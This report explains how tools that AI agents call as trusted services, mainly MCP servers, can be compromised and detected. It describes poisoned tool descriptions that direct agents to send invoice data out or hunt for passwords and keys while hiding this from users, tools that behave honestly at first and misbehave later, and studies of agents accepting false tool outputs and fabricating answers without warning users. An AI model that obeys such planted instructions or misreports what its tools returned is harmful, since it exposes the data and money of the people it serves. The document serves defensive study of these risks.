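# How compromised tools used by AI agents as trusted services can be detected

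## What is a tool invoked as a trusted service, and how can it be compromised?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and calls other programs, known as tools, along the way. A tool may search the web, query a database, run code or check a payment, and it may belong to the institution that runs the agent or to an outside company. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a loop in which software turns the model's output into actions, tools execute them, and the results go back to the model, which picks the next step. A wrong result can therefore affect everything the agent does afterwards.

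A tool is a trusted service when an institution has approved it once and the institution's agents then use the tool's answers without checking each one. This saves work, since an agent that had to confirm every search result or account balance elsewhere would have little use for the tool. But the tool can change after it is approved. An attacker who takes it over usually leaves its name, credentials and place on the approved list unchanged, so agents keep calling it. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an entry in the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how attackers compromise harmless tools that an agent already uses and so gain a lasting influence on its actions.

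### One call from start to finish

Agents commonly find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. An MCP client is the part of the agent's application that exchanges messages with the server. The steps below follow the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

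Suppose a bank's agent prepares outgoing payments. Before it pays a new recipient, it calls check_payee, a tool run by a specialist company.

The client first requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the list gives a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. It may also include a schema for the tool's output and annotations, such as one that marks the tool as read-only. The model chooses among tools largely by their descriptions. At this stage the bank can read the whole list but none of the code behind it. The annotations don't reliably show what that code does, because the server's owner writes them. In a post on the limits of annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) point out that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

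Next the model selects check_payee and fills in a name and an account number, and the client sends them. The bank can log exactly what it sent, as the specification recommends. An employee who has to confirm the call sees the tool's name and the arguments. Neither the log nor the confirmation shows what the program then does inside the company's systems, where it may look up the account in a fraud database, skip the lookup, or copy the details to somebody else.

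The tool then returns its answer as text or structured data, along with a marker for errors. The client can check the answer against the schema, which catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs. This check doesn't catch a false answer of "no concerns" about a fraudulent payee, because it has the same form as a true one.

Finally, the agent releases the payment. The bank has a full record of this step, which shows that the agent followed its procedure.

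Descriptions can change after approval. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients, but a dishonest operator can omit it, and the client may then receive the new text without warning the next time it fetches the list. The specification also allows the list to vary with the caller's credentials. This is sensible for access control, but it means two institutions can see different tools at the same address without the server breaching the protocol.

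Agents also use tools through connections that developers write by hand. The steps are the same, except that the tool's description is usually in the institution's own code, where the tool owner can't change it.

MCP clients decide which servers to trust, and MCP's maintainers write that, in practice, most clients trust any server that has been installed. A listing in the public MCP registry adds little assurance. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) notes that publishers only had to prove they owned a code repository or a web domain, and that listings involved no code review or malware scan.

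### Local and hosted tools

What a user can monitor depends on where the tool's code runs. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification defines two standard ways for MCP to carry messages, stdio and Streamable HTTP. With stdio, the client starts the server as a program on its own machine. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends web requests to a server that normally runs on somebody else's machine.

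A local tool is dangerous because it runs with the client's privileges. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that users can't see which commands such a tool executes. The institution that owns the machine can still record which files the tool opens, which other programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. It can also keep a copy of the code and compare it with the next version. If the tool is hosted, the operator holds all of this evidence, and the caller has only the tool list, its own requests, the answers and their timing.

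Hosted and local servers also differ in how a malicious change arrives. The operator of a hosted server can alter descriptions at will or on a timer, as *Why MCP security is different* explains, whereas a local server needs a package update, which gives the user a chance to inspect it. Users can easily lose that chance, because some installation settings make the agent's application fetch the newest version at every launch, as *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes.

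Local tools appear to outnumber hosted ones. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole public registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. The records show that 73.1% listed a package to install and 35.9% listed a remote address, so some listed both. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an earlier measurement of 8,060 servers in which stdio was also dominant. These figures count servers, not calls, so a hosted service that thousands of institutions use every day counts the same as a hobby project. The boundary between local and hosted tools is also unclear, because a local server is often a thin wrapper that forwards each request to a hosted service. Monitoring the machine then reveals only an ordinary request to the vendor's usual address.

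### Where a compromise leaves a trace

*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to compromise a tool that runs locally: publishing a malicious clone of a popular server, taking over a maintainer's account to push a malicious update, and tampering with a component the server depends on. If the tool is hosted, an attacker can break into the operator's systems, or the operator can be the attacker. An attacker could also redirect the tool's address. Kraishan found 370 servers, 4.2% of those with more than one version, whose remote address had moved to a different host while their registry name stayed the same. Many of these moves may be innocent, such as a change of hosting company, but Kraishan did not contact the servers to check.

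What the caller can notice depends more on which part of the tool the attacker changes than on how the attacker gained access. Zhao and colleagues divide a tool into its description, its internal logic and its output. An attacker can abuse the output by falsifying it or by hiding instructions in it, and can make any of these attacks take effect only under certain conditions.

| What changes | Where the trace is | If the tool is local | If the tool is hosted |
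|---|---|---|---|
| The description | The tool list | Caller can see it | Caller can see it |
| The answers become false | The values returned | Caller needs to know the right answer | Caller needs to know the right answer |
| The answers carry instructions to the agent | The text returned | Caller can see it | Caller can see it |
| The answers stay right, but the tool does something hidden | Network traffic, files and processes where the tool runs | Caller can see it by monitoring the machine | Only the operator can see it |
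| Any of these, under a trigger | The same place, while the condition holds | As above, at the right moment | As above, at the right moment |

**A changed description** can influence the agent before it makes any call. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives examples: a sentence telling the model to always choose this tool first, instructions that alter how the model fills in the arguments, and zero-width characters that hide text from a human reviewer. A caller that stored the approved tool list can compare it with the current one. However, a change alone is weak evidence of compromise, because changes are common. Of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently, which Kraishan defines as keeping the same identifiers while the meaning or destination changes.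 The registry does not store the descriptions of individual tools, so a caller that kept no copy cannot use the registry to check whether they changed.

When a tool gives **false answers**, its description, format and error marker stay the same. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of an amount that belongs to the wrong entity. The amount passes a plausibility check because it is positive and within a reasonable range, and only evidence of which entity it belongs to would expose the error. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that none of 14 models consistently resisted such values across web search, a code runner and a second AI model used as a tool.

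**Instructions in the answers** can work because a language model reads data and commands through the same channel. The check_payee tool might return a correct verdict with a comment instructing the agent to send the customer's payment history to some address. Anyone who reads the answer can see the instruction, but it does not prove that the tool is compromised, because a sound search tool will also return a web page in which a stranger has planted the same sentence.

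**A hidden action** is something a compromised tool does besides its normal work, such as sending data to the attacker, while its description and answers stay the same. Yuan and colleagues call such a tool a trojan. The trojaned tool t has the same interface as the uncompromised original t₀, and for every input x it returns the same output, O(t, x) = O(t₀, x). An unofficial server for the Postmark email service, for instance, secretly copied an attacker on every message it sent. Because a trojaned tool's description and answers match the original's, no method that reads only these can detect it.

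**A trigger** is the condition under which the tool misbehaves, such as a date, a particular customer or a particular account number. The rest of the time, the tool acts normally. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a weather server built to work properly at first, then switch to malicious tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. A tester who approved the server after four calls would have seen nothing wrong. A trigger that depends on the caller or the content of the request is even harder to detect, because further test calls may never meet the condition.

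### Detection rate, false-positive rate and base rate

Whether a detector is useful depends on three rates. The detection rate is the share of compromised tools, or of bad calls, that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound tools or calls that it flags. The base rate is the share of all tools or calls that are compromised, and improving the detector does not change it.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested how well agents built on six models detect faults inserted into their tools, over 1,920 trials. When a tool reported its own error, the agents noticed 91.3% of the time. When it returned a wrong value in the proper format, their detection rate was 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong (the false-positive rate). The 58.8% alone would overstate how well the agents detect wrong values, because much of it could come from a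 general tendency to report problems.

The base rate enters when somebody has to act on the alarms. Suppose that one task in 1,000 meets a false value, and that the rates from the experiment hold. Out of 10,000 tasks, ten are affected and the agents notice about six. They also raise some 2,680 alarms over the other 9,990. Roughly one alarm in 450 is right. In general, with detection rate d, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

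share of alarms that are right = d·b ÷ (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

When b is small, the result depends mostly on f. Yuan and colleagues' detector wrongly flags only 0.8% of sound tool calls, but if one call in 1,000 were bad, it would give about eight false alarms for every true one, even if it caught every bad call. In the benchmark they tested it on, 24,756 of the 25,980 cases are trojaned, so nearly every alarm is bound to be right. It also matters whether false alarms are counted per call or per tool, because at 0.8% per call, a sound tool that receives 2,000 calls a day sets off 16 false alarms daily.

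Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. To measure the precision of a scanner that searches server code for security weaknesses, Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand. Of these, 165 were real, a precision of 0.56. For one type of weakness, code that lets outsiders run commands, only 7 of 42 findings were real.

### The payee-checking service in numbers

In the invented check_payee example, fifty banks use the same hosted checking service, and each sends it 2,000 payees a day. The service normally flags 2.2% of them as suspicious, or 44 a day at each bank and 2,200 across all fifty. For simplicity, every payee it flags really is bad.

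An attacker then gains control of the service and changes it to clear accounts of the attacker's choosing. It now flags 2.0% of payees, or 40 a day at each bank. About one bad payee in eleven gets through, which is four a day at each bank and 200 a day across all fifty. This is a compromise by false answers with a trigger, because the service gives false answers only about the chosen accounts. The tool's description, its address and the form of its answers stay the same. Because the service is hosted, no bank can inspect its code or watch its traffic, and each bank sees only its own 2,000 answers.

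## Why does a compromised tool look normal to the agent and the institution that call it?

In the check_payee example, each bank receives 1,960 clearances a day from the compromised service, and four of them are false. To find those four, a bank would have to look up all 1,960 payees in another fraud database, and it pays for the service because it doesn't have one.

With most tools, the institution has nothing to compare the answer with, because it lacks the tool's data or because doing the work itself would cost more than the answer is worth. The agent has nothing to compare it with either. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) points out that live readings, current statuses and records in private systems change after a model's training, so the model can reach them only through a tool. A model that requests an account balance, for example, has no remembered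 balance to compare with the number the tool returns.

The caller could check some tools by repeating their work. A strong model can do much of the arithmetic it sends to a code runner, and it may already know some of the facts it looks up. Later events also show whether some answers were right. For example, a bank will hear from a customer whose money went to a fraudster, but perhaps only weeks after the payment.

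Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, include this limit in their model of the attack. Their agent can check whether a tool's answers are consistent and can express doubt, but it has no independent source and no direct access to the truth. They call this a "grounding paradox" because relying on outside sources makes a model less likely to invent facts but also lets whoever controls those sources mislead it.

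### What authentication establishes

When a client connects to a hosted server, it normally checks a certificate, which establishes that the program at the other end holds the private key for that web address. Encryption then prevents outsiders from reading or altering messages in transit. If the server requires an access token, the token identifies the caller.

If an attacker takes over the systems of the company that runs check_payee, the attacker can reply from the company's own address and with its key. The certificate is valid, and encryption protects the false clearance in transit. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the trusted server itself is the adversary, and distinguishes it from a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone interferes with messages between two honest parties.

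In a guest post for VentureBeat, security engineer Nik Kale compares agents' tools to sites on the early web. Certificates gave users strong assurance of a site's identity but did not show whether the site deserved their trust. Kale expects the same mistake with agents' tools if the industry treats proof of identity as proof of good behaviour.

The agent's permissions make the problem worse. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the agent as a "confused deputy", a program that uses its user's authority while acting on information from a less trusted party. The check_payee service cannot move money, but the bank's agent can, and a false clearance is enough to make it do so for the attacker. The bank's access controls don't flag the payment because the agent is authorised to make it.

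### Microsoft's invoice scenario

In June 2026, Microsoft published a scenario in which an approved tool steals invoice data even though every action is permitted. Microsoft names no affected organisation, but it based the scenario on techniques that researchers had seen used against business agents that year.

A finance team builds an agent to help analysts handle supplier invoices. The agent has three tools: a database of approved suppliers, an email connector and an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details against a reference database. The team's service owner reviews and approves the outside server, but nobody carries out a separate security review.

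The attack begins when a developer updates the outside server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same. The formatting guidance in the longer description, which the agent reads, now includes an instruction to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the call as an extra parameter. The stated reason is that fraud detection requires it. Updating a description is ordinary maintenance that the server's developers are entitled to do.

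Next, the agent receives the new description. If the company has no re-approval step, it takes effect without anyone reading it. Microsoft calls this phase "silent re-trust".

An analyst then asks the agent a routine question about a supplier. The agent follows the description, fetches the invoices and includes the summary in its call to the outside server. Its database query runs with the analyst's permissions. The outside server is on the company's list of allowed servers because the team added it when they approved the tool.

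Finally, the server returns a plausible "validated" result and records the invoice summary at an address that the attacker controls. The analyst sees nothing wrong with the answer. Microsoft notes that there may be no alert under default settings.

A reviewer who examined any one of these events would find that it was permitted. Only the combination is suspicious, because a question about one supplier is no reason to send thirty invoices to an outside company. Microsoft therefore recommends reviewing a changed description as strictly as a change to the agent's own instructions. It also advises companies to inspect outgoing calls for sensitive data, require human approval for high-impact actions, and link the logs of different systems so that unusual sequences stand out.

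The scenario is fairly easy for the defender because the poisoned description was in a tool list that the company could read, and the stolen data passed through the company's own agent. If the attacker had only wanted the server to confirm a false bank account, the description would have stayed the same and the call would have carried no extra data. An employee asked to approve the payment would have seen the word "validated".

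### How often agents accept false answers

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, from September 2026, tests whether agents notice when a tool returns a wrong result, as an institution might hope they would. The researchers gave 14 models a web search, a second AI model that summarised documents, and a code runner. They changed only the part of each tool's correct result that mattered for the answer. For instance, a search for the German chancellor returned Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. One summary said that a well-known AI design uses convolution, when it uses attention. The code runner's numbers were wrong by a factor of up to two, and in half of the problems they also had the wrong sign.

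The researchers report two measures:

adoption rate = runs in which the agent's final answer contains the false content ÷ runs in which a tool returned it

override rate = the same ratio, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts

A high adoption rate doesn't by itself show bad judgement, because an agent that accepts a search result about something it can't know is using the tool as intended. The override rate is also needed because it covers the cases in which the model had the right answer and gave it up.

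| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second AI model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code runner | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages over the 14 models, and individual models differ widely. With the code runner, Muse-Glimmer-30B gave up 4.7% of its correct answers and GPT-5.4-nano gave up 60.2%. Less plausible errors misled the agents less often. When the search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the adoption rate was 12.6%.

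Agents relied on a tool more when they knew less about the subject. For web search, the adoption rate was 59.7% on facts that never change and 76.6% on facts that change quickly. For summaries of research papers, it was 24.0% when the paper was older than the models' training data and 55.4% when it was newer. In another test, agents used a second AI model's report to answer multiple-choice questions about a long text they could not read themselves, and they adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time. A payee check most resembles this last test because the agent has no knowledge of its own about the account.

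The researchers also ran the search test on four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using 90 of the questions. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3% and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. Greater capability did not remove the problem within this group, though stronger models released since then may do better.

Many agents noted problems in their reasoning but did not warn the user. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two versions of the Qwen3 model. In runs where these models adopted a false number from the code runner, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, and the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. The conflict figures are generous because they include remarks about rounding and formatting. Across the search and code-runner tests, only 4.2% of the final answers containing false content warned the user. Muse-Glimmer-30B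 gave two thirds of those warnings, and without it the share falls to 1.5%. An institution that reads only its agents' final answers therefore misses most of the problems noted in their reasoning. Storing the reasoning would help, though the providers of the GPT and Gemini models release only summaries of it.

The doubt is also visible in the models' internal activations. In three models whose internal workings can be inspected, a simple classifier used these activations to distinguish correct code runner output from false output with almost no errors, even when the model accepted both. The test used arithmetic, which these models can largely do themselves, so it doesn't show that a model's activations would also reveal a false answer about a stranger's bank account.

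How much a model trusts information depends partly on how it arrives. When six of the models received the same false numbers as information from the user instead of from a tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool to call. For web search, the change made almost no difference.

Telling agents to verify helps a little. When the researchers instructed six models to resolve conflicts by making further tool calls, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for the second AI model and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code runner. Accuracy with sound tools barely changed. Telling the agents instead to compare the tool's answer with their own knowledge lowered adoption further for search and the second AI model, but also made the agents less accurate when those tools were right.

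The modest gains make sense because repeating a call in these tests returned the same false content, as it would with a compromised service. Verification works when the agent can reach a second source that the attacker doesn't control. Fifty banks that all use one payee-checking company may not have such a source.

Two other remedies had small effects. Labeling false search results as low-reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, but the operator of a compromised tool would not attach that label to its own answers. Further training on examples of resisting false results lowered adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and the model with that drop became slightly less accurate when the results were correct.

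Agents can also ignore evidence from a tool that its output may be wrong. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a trained predictor that sorts research papers into 40 subjects. The largest agent's answers matched the predictor's in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases, even on a group of papers for which the predictor was right only 30% of the time. The tool also provided a separate score that flags doubtful predictions, but in 83% of queries the agent made one call, read the predicted subject and stopped. Agreement rose from about 60% to 98% as the models grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. These were all small Qwen2.5 models, and they were prompted to consult the tools before answering. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, larger models generally adopted fewer false answers, so the trend Wang and Vemuri found may not extend beyond small models.

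Zhan and colleagues tested how well older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could judge factual claims from ten retrieved passages. When half of the passages were false, the five models reached wrong verdicts 36% to 76% of the time, excluding cases where they declined to decide. Without false passages, they were wrong 5% to 15% of the time. A single false passage among the ten raised the average error rate to 40.2%.

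False passages in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the agents 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for vague rumours. These rates may not hold for current models, but they suggest that a compromised service can mislead an agent in its usual plain format, without persuasive language.

### Faults without an error message

Agents handle failed tool calls much better when the tool returns an error. Sethi and colleagues had a model call a tool that returned nothing usable, and counted how often the model gave a value without a warning or invented a reason for withholding it. This never happened under a typical business prompt when the tool returned an error status, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, and three other models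 showed the same pattern.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar difference in longer tasks. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and inserted faults such as timeouts, refused permissions and incomplete results. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents reached the right answer 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% of runs, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

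Runs ended in fabrication most often when the tool returned incomplete results, at 38.3%. In one case, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half of the rows. When the tool refused permission, the agent said in 78.1% of runs that it had no answer.

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behaviour "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first sees them and builds on them. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in only 7.0% of runs.

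Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model, supported by ordinary code, to check the agent's answer against what the tools returned. This monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

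Neither remedy can easily be applied to a compromised tool that returns false answers. If check_payee returns a false "no concerns", the retrieval has still succeeded, so the agent would truthfully report success. The monitor rejects an answer when its values appear in no tool output, but the false clearance does appear in the tool's output. Both methods keep the agent's answers consistent with what its tools return, which protects the institution only if the tools are sound. The faults in both studies also resembled accidents, with blank fields and missing rows that gave the agents at least some chance to notice. An attacker can avoid leaving such signs.

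### What signatures and pinned versions establish

If the agent is unlikely to notice, the institution has to rely on checks of the tool itself. A digital signature on a software package lets a user confirm that the holder of a particular key released the file and that nobody has altered it since. Provenance records show how the publisher built the package, and a software bill of materials lists its components. These checks stop an attacker who replaces a file on a download site or publishes an imitation without the genuine publisher's key.

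Signature checks don't stop a dishonest owner, or an attacker who has gained control of the publisher's release system and signs a malicious update with the proper key. Kale describes another gap, in which a tool passes every check when it is published, then begins copying its users' requests weeks later through a change on its server. The signature still matches because the signed file hasn't changed. With a hosted tool, that file may be a small connector, while the code that produces the answers runs on machines that the signature doesn't cover.

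Pinning a package means fixing the exact version that a machine may run. This prevents a new release from arriving unannounced, but only if the pin also covers the other packages the tool depends on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests in which the pin often didn't cover them. The security company Corelight had configured an MCP server on an administrator's workstation to run one fixed release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the library that handled cryptography.

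This happened because the program that started the server skipped the project's lock file, which lists every dependency with a fingerprint of its contents. Whenever the program rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions the public registry then offered, but the release number stayed the same. In a wider review of 35 servers, Corelight found 23 whose recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. The servers came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own laboratory, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

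Zorz reports no malicious package among the changes on the workstation. The tests show an opening that an attacker could use, which is serious because the workstation's MCP servers had access to systems such as the company's firewall. A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours, but a server that refreshes its dependencies every couple of days has many chances to download one.

The frequent changes also make a common warning sign less reliable. *MCP04:2025*, guidance from the security foundation OWASP, advises users to look for silent installations of new dependencies. On Corelight's workstation, that sign would have appeared every couple of days while the server was apparently sound.

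Pinning can keep a tool's code from changing. Corelight installed five servers from complete lock files, switched off update checks and started them 457 times over two weeks. The installed packages matched the original list every time. But pinned code becomes outdated and keeps any security flaws that newer versions fix. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the starting program would have fetched that day. Someone must therefore keep deciding which updates to accept, and may accept a malicious one. A caller can't pin a hosted tool, because the operator chooses which code runs.

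### What re-approval and scans establish

A client can store a fingerprint of a tool's definition when somebody approves it and ask for approval again if the definition changes. This would have interrupted Microsoft's invoice scenario at its second phase. It also addresses a real campaign that *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes. In August 2026, a GitHub account submitted 23 changes to unrelated software projects, most of them adding a remote MCP server called productivity-suite. The server formatted and summarised text normally for the first three calls. After that, its tool descriptions and prompts instructed the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user.

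A brief trial would have missed this. A client that compared fingerprints would have detected the change the next time it fetched the definitions, if it compared the server's prompts as well as its tool list. When Fogel reviewed the 23 changes, the projects had merged none of them through GitHub's usual mechanism.

With local tools too, a fingerprint can reveal changes only to what it covers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite MCPoison, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that led coding agents to keep trusting an approved tool configuration after someone changed the program it would run.

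Re-approval works only if a person reads the new text and recognises the danger. Kraishan's registry data showed that changes are common, so most approval requests will concern harmless edits, and reviewers who approve hundreds of those may stop reading closely. Re-approval also misses a service that starts giving false answers without changing its definition, because only a changed definition triggers a request.

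Scanning a tool's code before use can reveal weaknesses, if the code is accessible. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such scan in this group, which covered 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. The scanner produced 27,123 reports of possible security flaws. The researchers tried to reproduce the flaws in 150 of these reports, drawn from a sample of 100 servers, in an isolated environment and succeeded with 124 (83%).

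Nearly a third of the reports involved a combination of tools. One server, for example, had a tool that ran commands but blocked dangerous ones, and another that wrote files. Someone could use the second tool to write a forbidden command into a file, then run the file with the first. Checking each tool separately would not reveal this vulnerability.

Zha and colleagues' scanner looks for mistakes that an outsider could exploit. They assume that the server is not malicious and that the attacker can't modify its code. The scanner reads copies of public code but not the third-party packages that a server uses, so it would miss a tampered dependency. A clean result therefore makes some future break-ins less likely, but it gives little evidence about whether one has already happened. Scanners that search for malicious code have trouble detecting trojaned tools, whose hidden action can resemble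 normal work such as sending an email.

Testing a tool by calling it has a similar limit, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues set out formally. Let r_t be the honest answer to call number t, and let N be the call at which the attacker's change takes effect. The server returns

r_t if t < N, and A(r_t) if t ≥ N,

where A is whatever alteration the attacker has chosen. As with the weather server that switched after a few calls, a test that stops before call N finds nothing wrong, and the attacker can raise N at little cost. A bank that sends 2,000 payees a day would pass a threshold of 10,000 calls within a working week, and few institutions would make 10,000 test calls before approving a tool. The postmark-mcp package followed the same pattern over a longer period, with fifteen clean releases before the malicious one.

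*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists possible triggers besides the number of calls, including a combination of ordinary terms, the contents of an email, a particular set of permissions and the history of a conversation. The number of combinations grows too quickly for anyone to try them all. The trigger may also depend on the system around the agent, in which case a test in a separate environment would never set it off.

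Rostamzadeh and colleagues built servers that behave honestly at first and later turn malicious, then connected them to agents running on several leading models. Some servers withheld information, some falsified it, and others tried to obtain data the tool should not access. On average, 69.5% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 42.7% when the researchers added a defence that records each server's behaviour during the honest period and compares its later answers with that record.

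## Can a baseline of a tool's outputs show that it has changed?

The defence that Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested relies on a baseline, a record of how a tool behaved when the institution believed it was sound. To build one, a tester sends a fixed set of probes to the tool and stores the answers. Later the tester sends the same probes again, measures the distance between the new and old answers, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit. If the tool can answer the same request in several ways, the tester has to send each probe many times to learn how much the answers vary when the tool has not changed.

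Comparing a tool's outputs with a baseline requires no access to its code or machines, so it works for hosted tools as well as local ones. It can only reveal changes that affect the outputs being compared, so it can't detect a trojaned tool that leaves those outputs unchanged.

### Tools that repeat their answers

The easiest tools to check are those that always give the same answer to the same request. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, store up to 512 valid requests for each tool, together with its answers. They strip out details that differ on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers. To check the tool later, they draw m probes at random from this bank, send them again and compute

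D = [d(a₁, b₁) + … + d(aₘ, bₘ)] ÷ m,

where aᵢ is the stored answer to probe i, bᵢ is the new answer, and d measures their difference on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, d is 0 if the two answers are identical and 1 if they aren't, so D is the share of probes whose answers have changed.

The researchers tried this on 77 tools, using replacement servers that kept the original descriptions but changed what ten of the tools returned. Exact comparison worked well for eight of the ten. It accepted the altered tool 15.4% of the time on average with 8 random probes, 0.6% of the time with 32, and never with 64 or more. It also never rejected an unchanged tool.

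The other two altered tools went undetected no matter how many probes the researchers sent. One worked on tables of numbers that the user had to create first, and the stored probes referred to tables that didn't exist. The other accepted so few kinds of request that the bank held only seven different probes, none of which triggered the altered behavior.

The two tools that the probes missed limited the check's benefit to an agent. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in nine with it, and all of the remaining wrong values came from those two tools. By the benchmark's measure, the agent completed every task in both cases, so an institution that tracked only its agents' success rate would not have noticed the wrong values.

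A stored answer can show only that a tool has changed since somebody stored it. If an attacker already controlled the tool then, the baseline contains the attacker's answers, and later answers match it. A known-answer test avoids this problem because the tester gets the correct answer from another source. Such a test is easy for a code runner, which can receive calculations with known results, and for a database of facts that rarely change. It is harder for a weather service or a search engine, whose correct answers change daily.

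### Known-answer tests for the payee service

A bank that uses check_payee could test it with accounts that the bank has already confirmed as fraudulent. Suppose that the compromised service lets through a random one in eleven bad payees, and that a sound service would flag every one of the test accounts. If q is the share let through and the bank sends n probes, then

chance of at least one false clearance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

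With q = 1/11 and n = 32, the chance is 95%. Thirty-two probes is a small number compared with the 2,000 payees the bank checks every day. But the number of probes needed grows quickly as the attack becomes more selective. At one bad payee in 100, the bank would need 299 probes for the same chance. Chen and colleagues found that detection followed this formula when they tested live tools that differed from the original on a known share of inputs.

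The calculation assumes that the service clears fraudulent accounts at random. In the invented attack, it clears accounts chosen by the attacker, which are unlikely to include any that the bank already knows to be fraudulent. The 32 probes would catch a service that had become worse at flagging bad payees in general, but they could easily miss this attack.

The service may also miss a test account without being compromised, for example because its fraud database dropped an old entry or failed to load a record. If an uncompromised service missed one known-bad account in 100, a bank that sent 32 probes a day would see at least one miss on 27% of days. An alarm at every miss would soon stop being useful, so the bank needs a rule that allows for some variation. Checking tools with less predictable answers requires such a rule from the start.

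### Comparing two sets of answers

Chen and colleagues surveyed 59 tools on published MCP servers and found that 16 gave varying answers to identical calls. Hosted AI models vary most, and most of the research on baselines concerns them. An agent may call such a model as a tool, for instance to summarise documents. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Different answers to the same prompt are therefore normal, so the tester has to compare a set of old answers with a set of new ones. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

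Suppose a model asked to choose a colour from a list chose blue in 30 of 50 runs when a tester built the baseline, but in only 15 of 50 runs today. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester mixes all 100 answers, deals them into two groups of 50 at random and counts the blues in each, then repeats this thousands of times. The permutation p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the two groups differ at least as much as the real ones did. Here it is about 0.005. If the tester raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, at most 5% of tests on an unchanged model will produce a false positive.

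Questions as simple as choosing among letters, numbers or colours can distinguish current models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed a p-value for each question and combined the results so that strong evidence from one question wasn't lost among the others. Using five questions and 250 requests, they detected most substitutions among 16 models. They estimated that an audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models they priced.

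Longer answers need a different measure of distance, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, counted the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. They then computed

distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

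If one unchanged model wrote both sets of answers, the distance between them is zero on average. If the model has changed, answers resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set, and the distance is larger.

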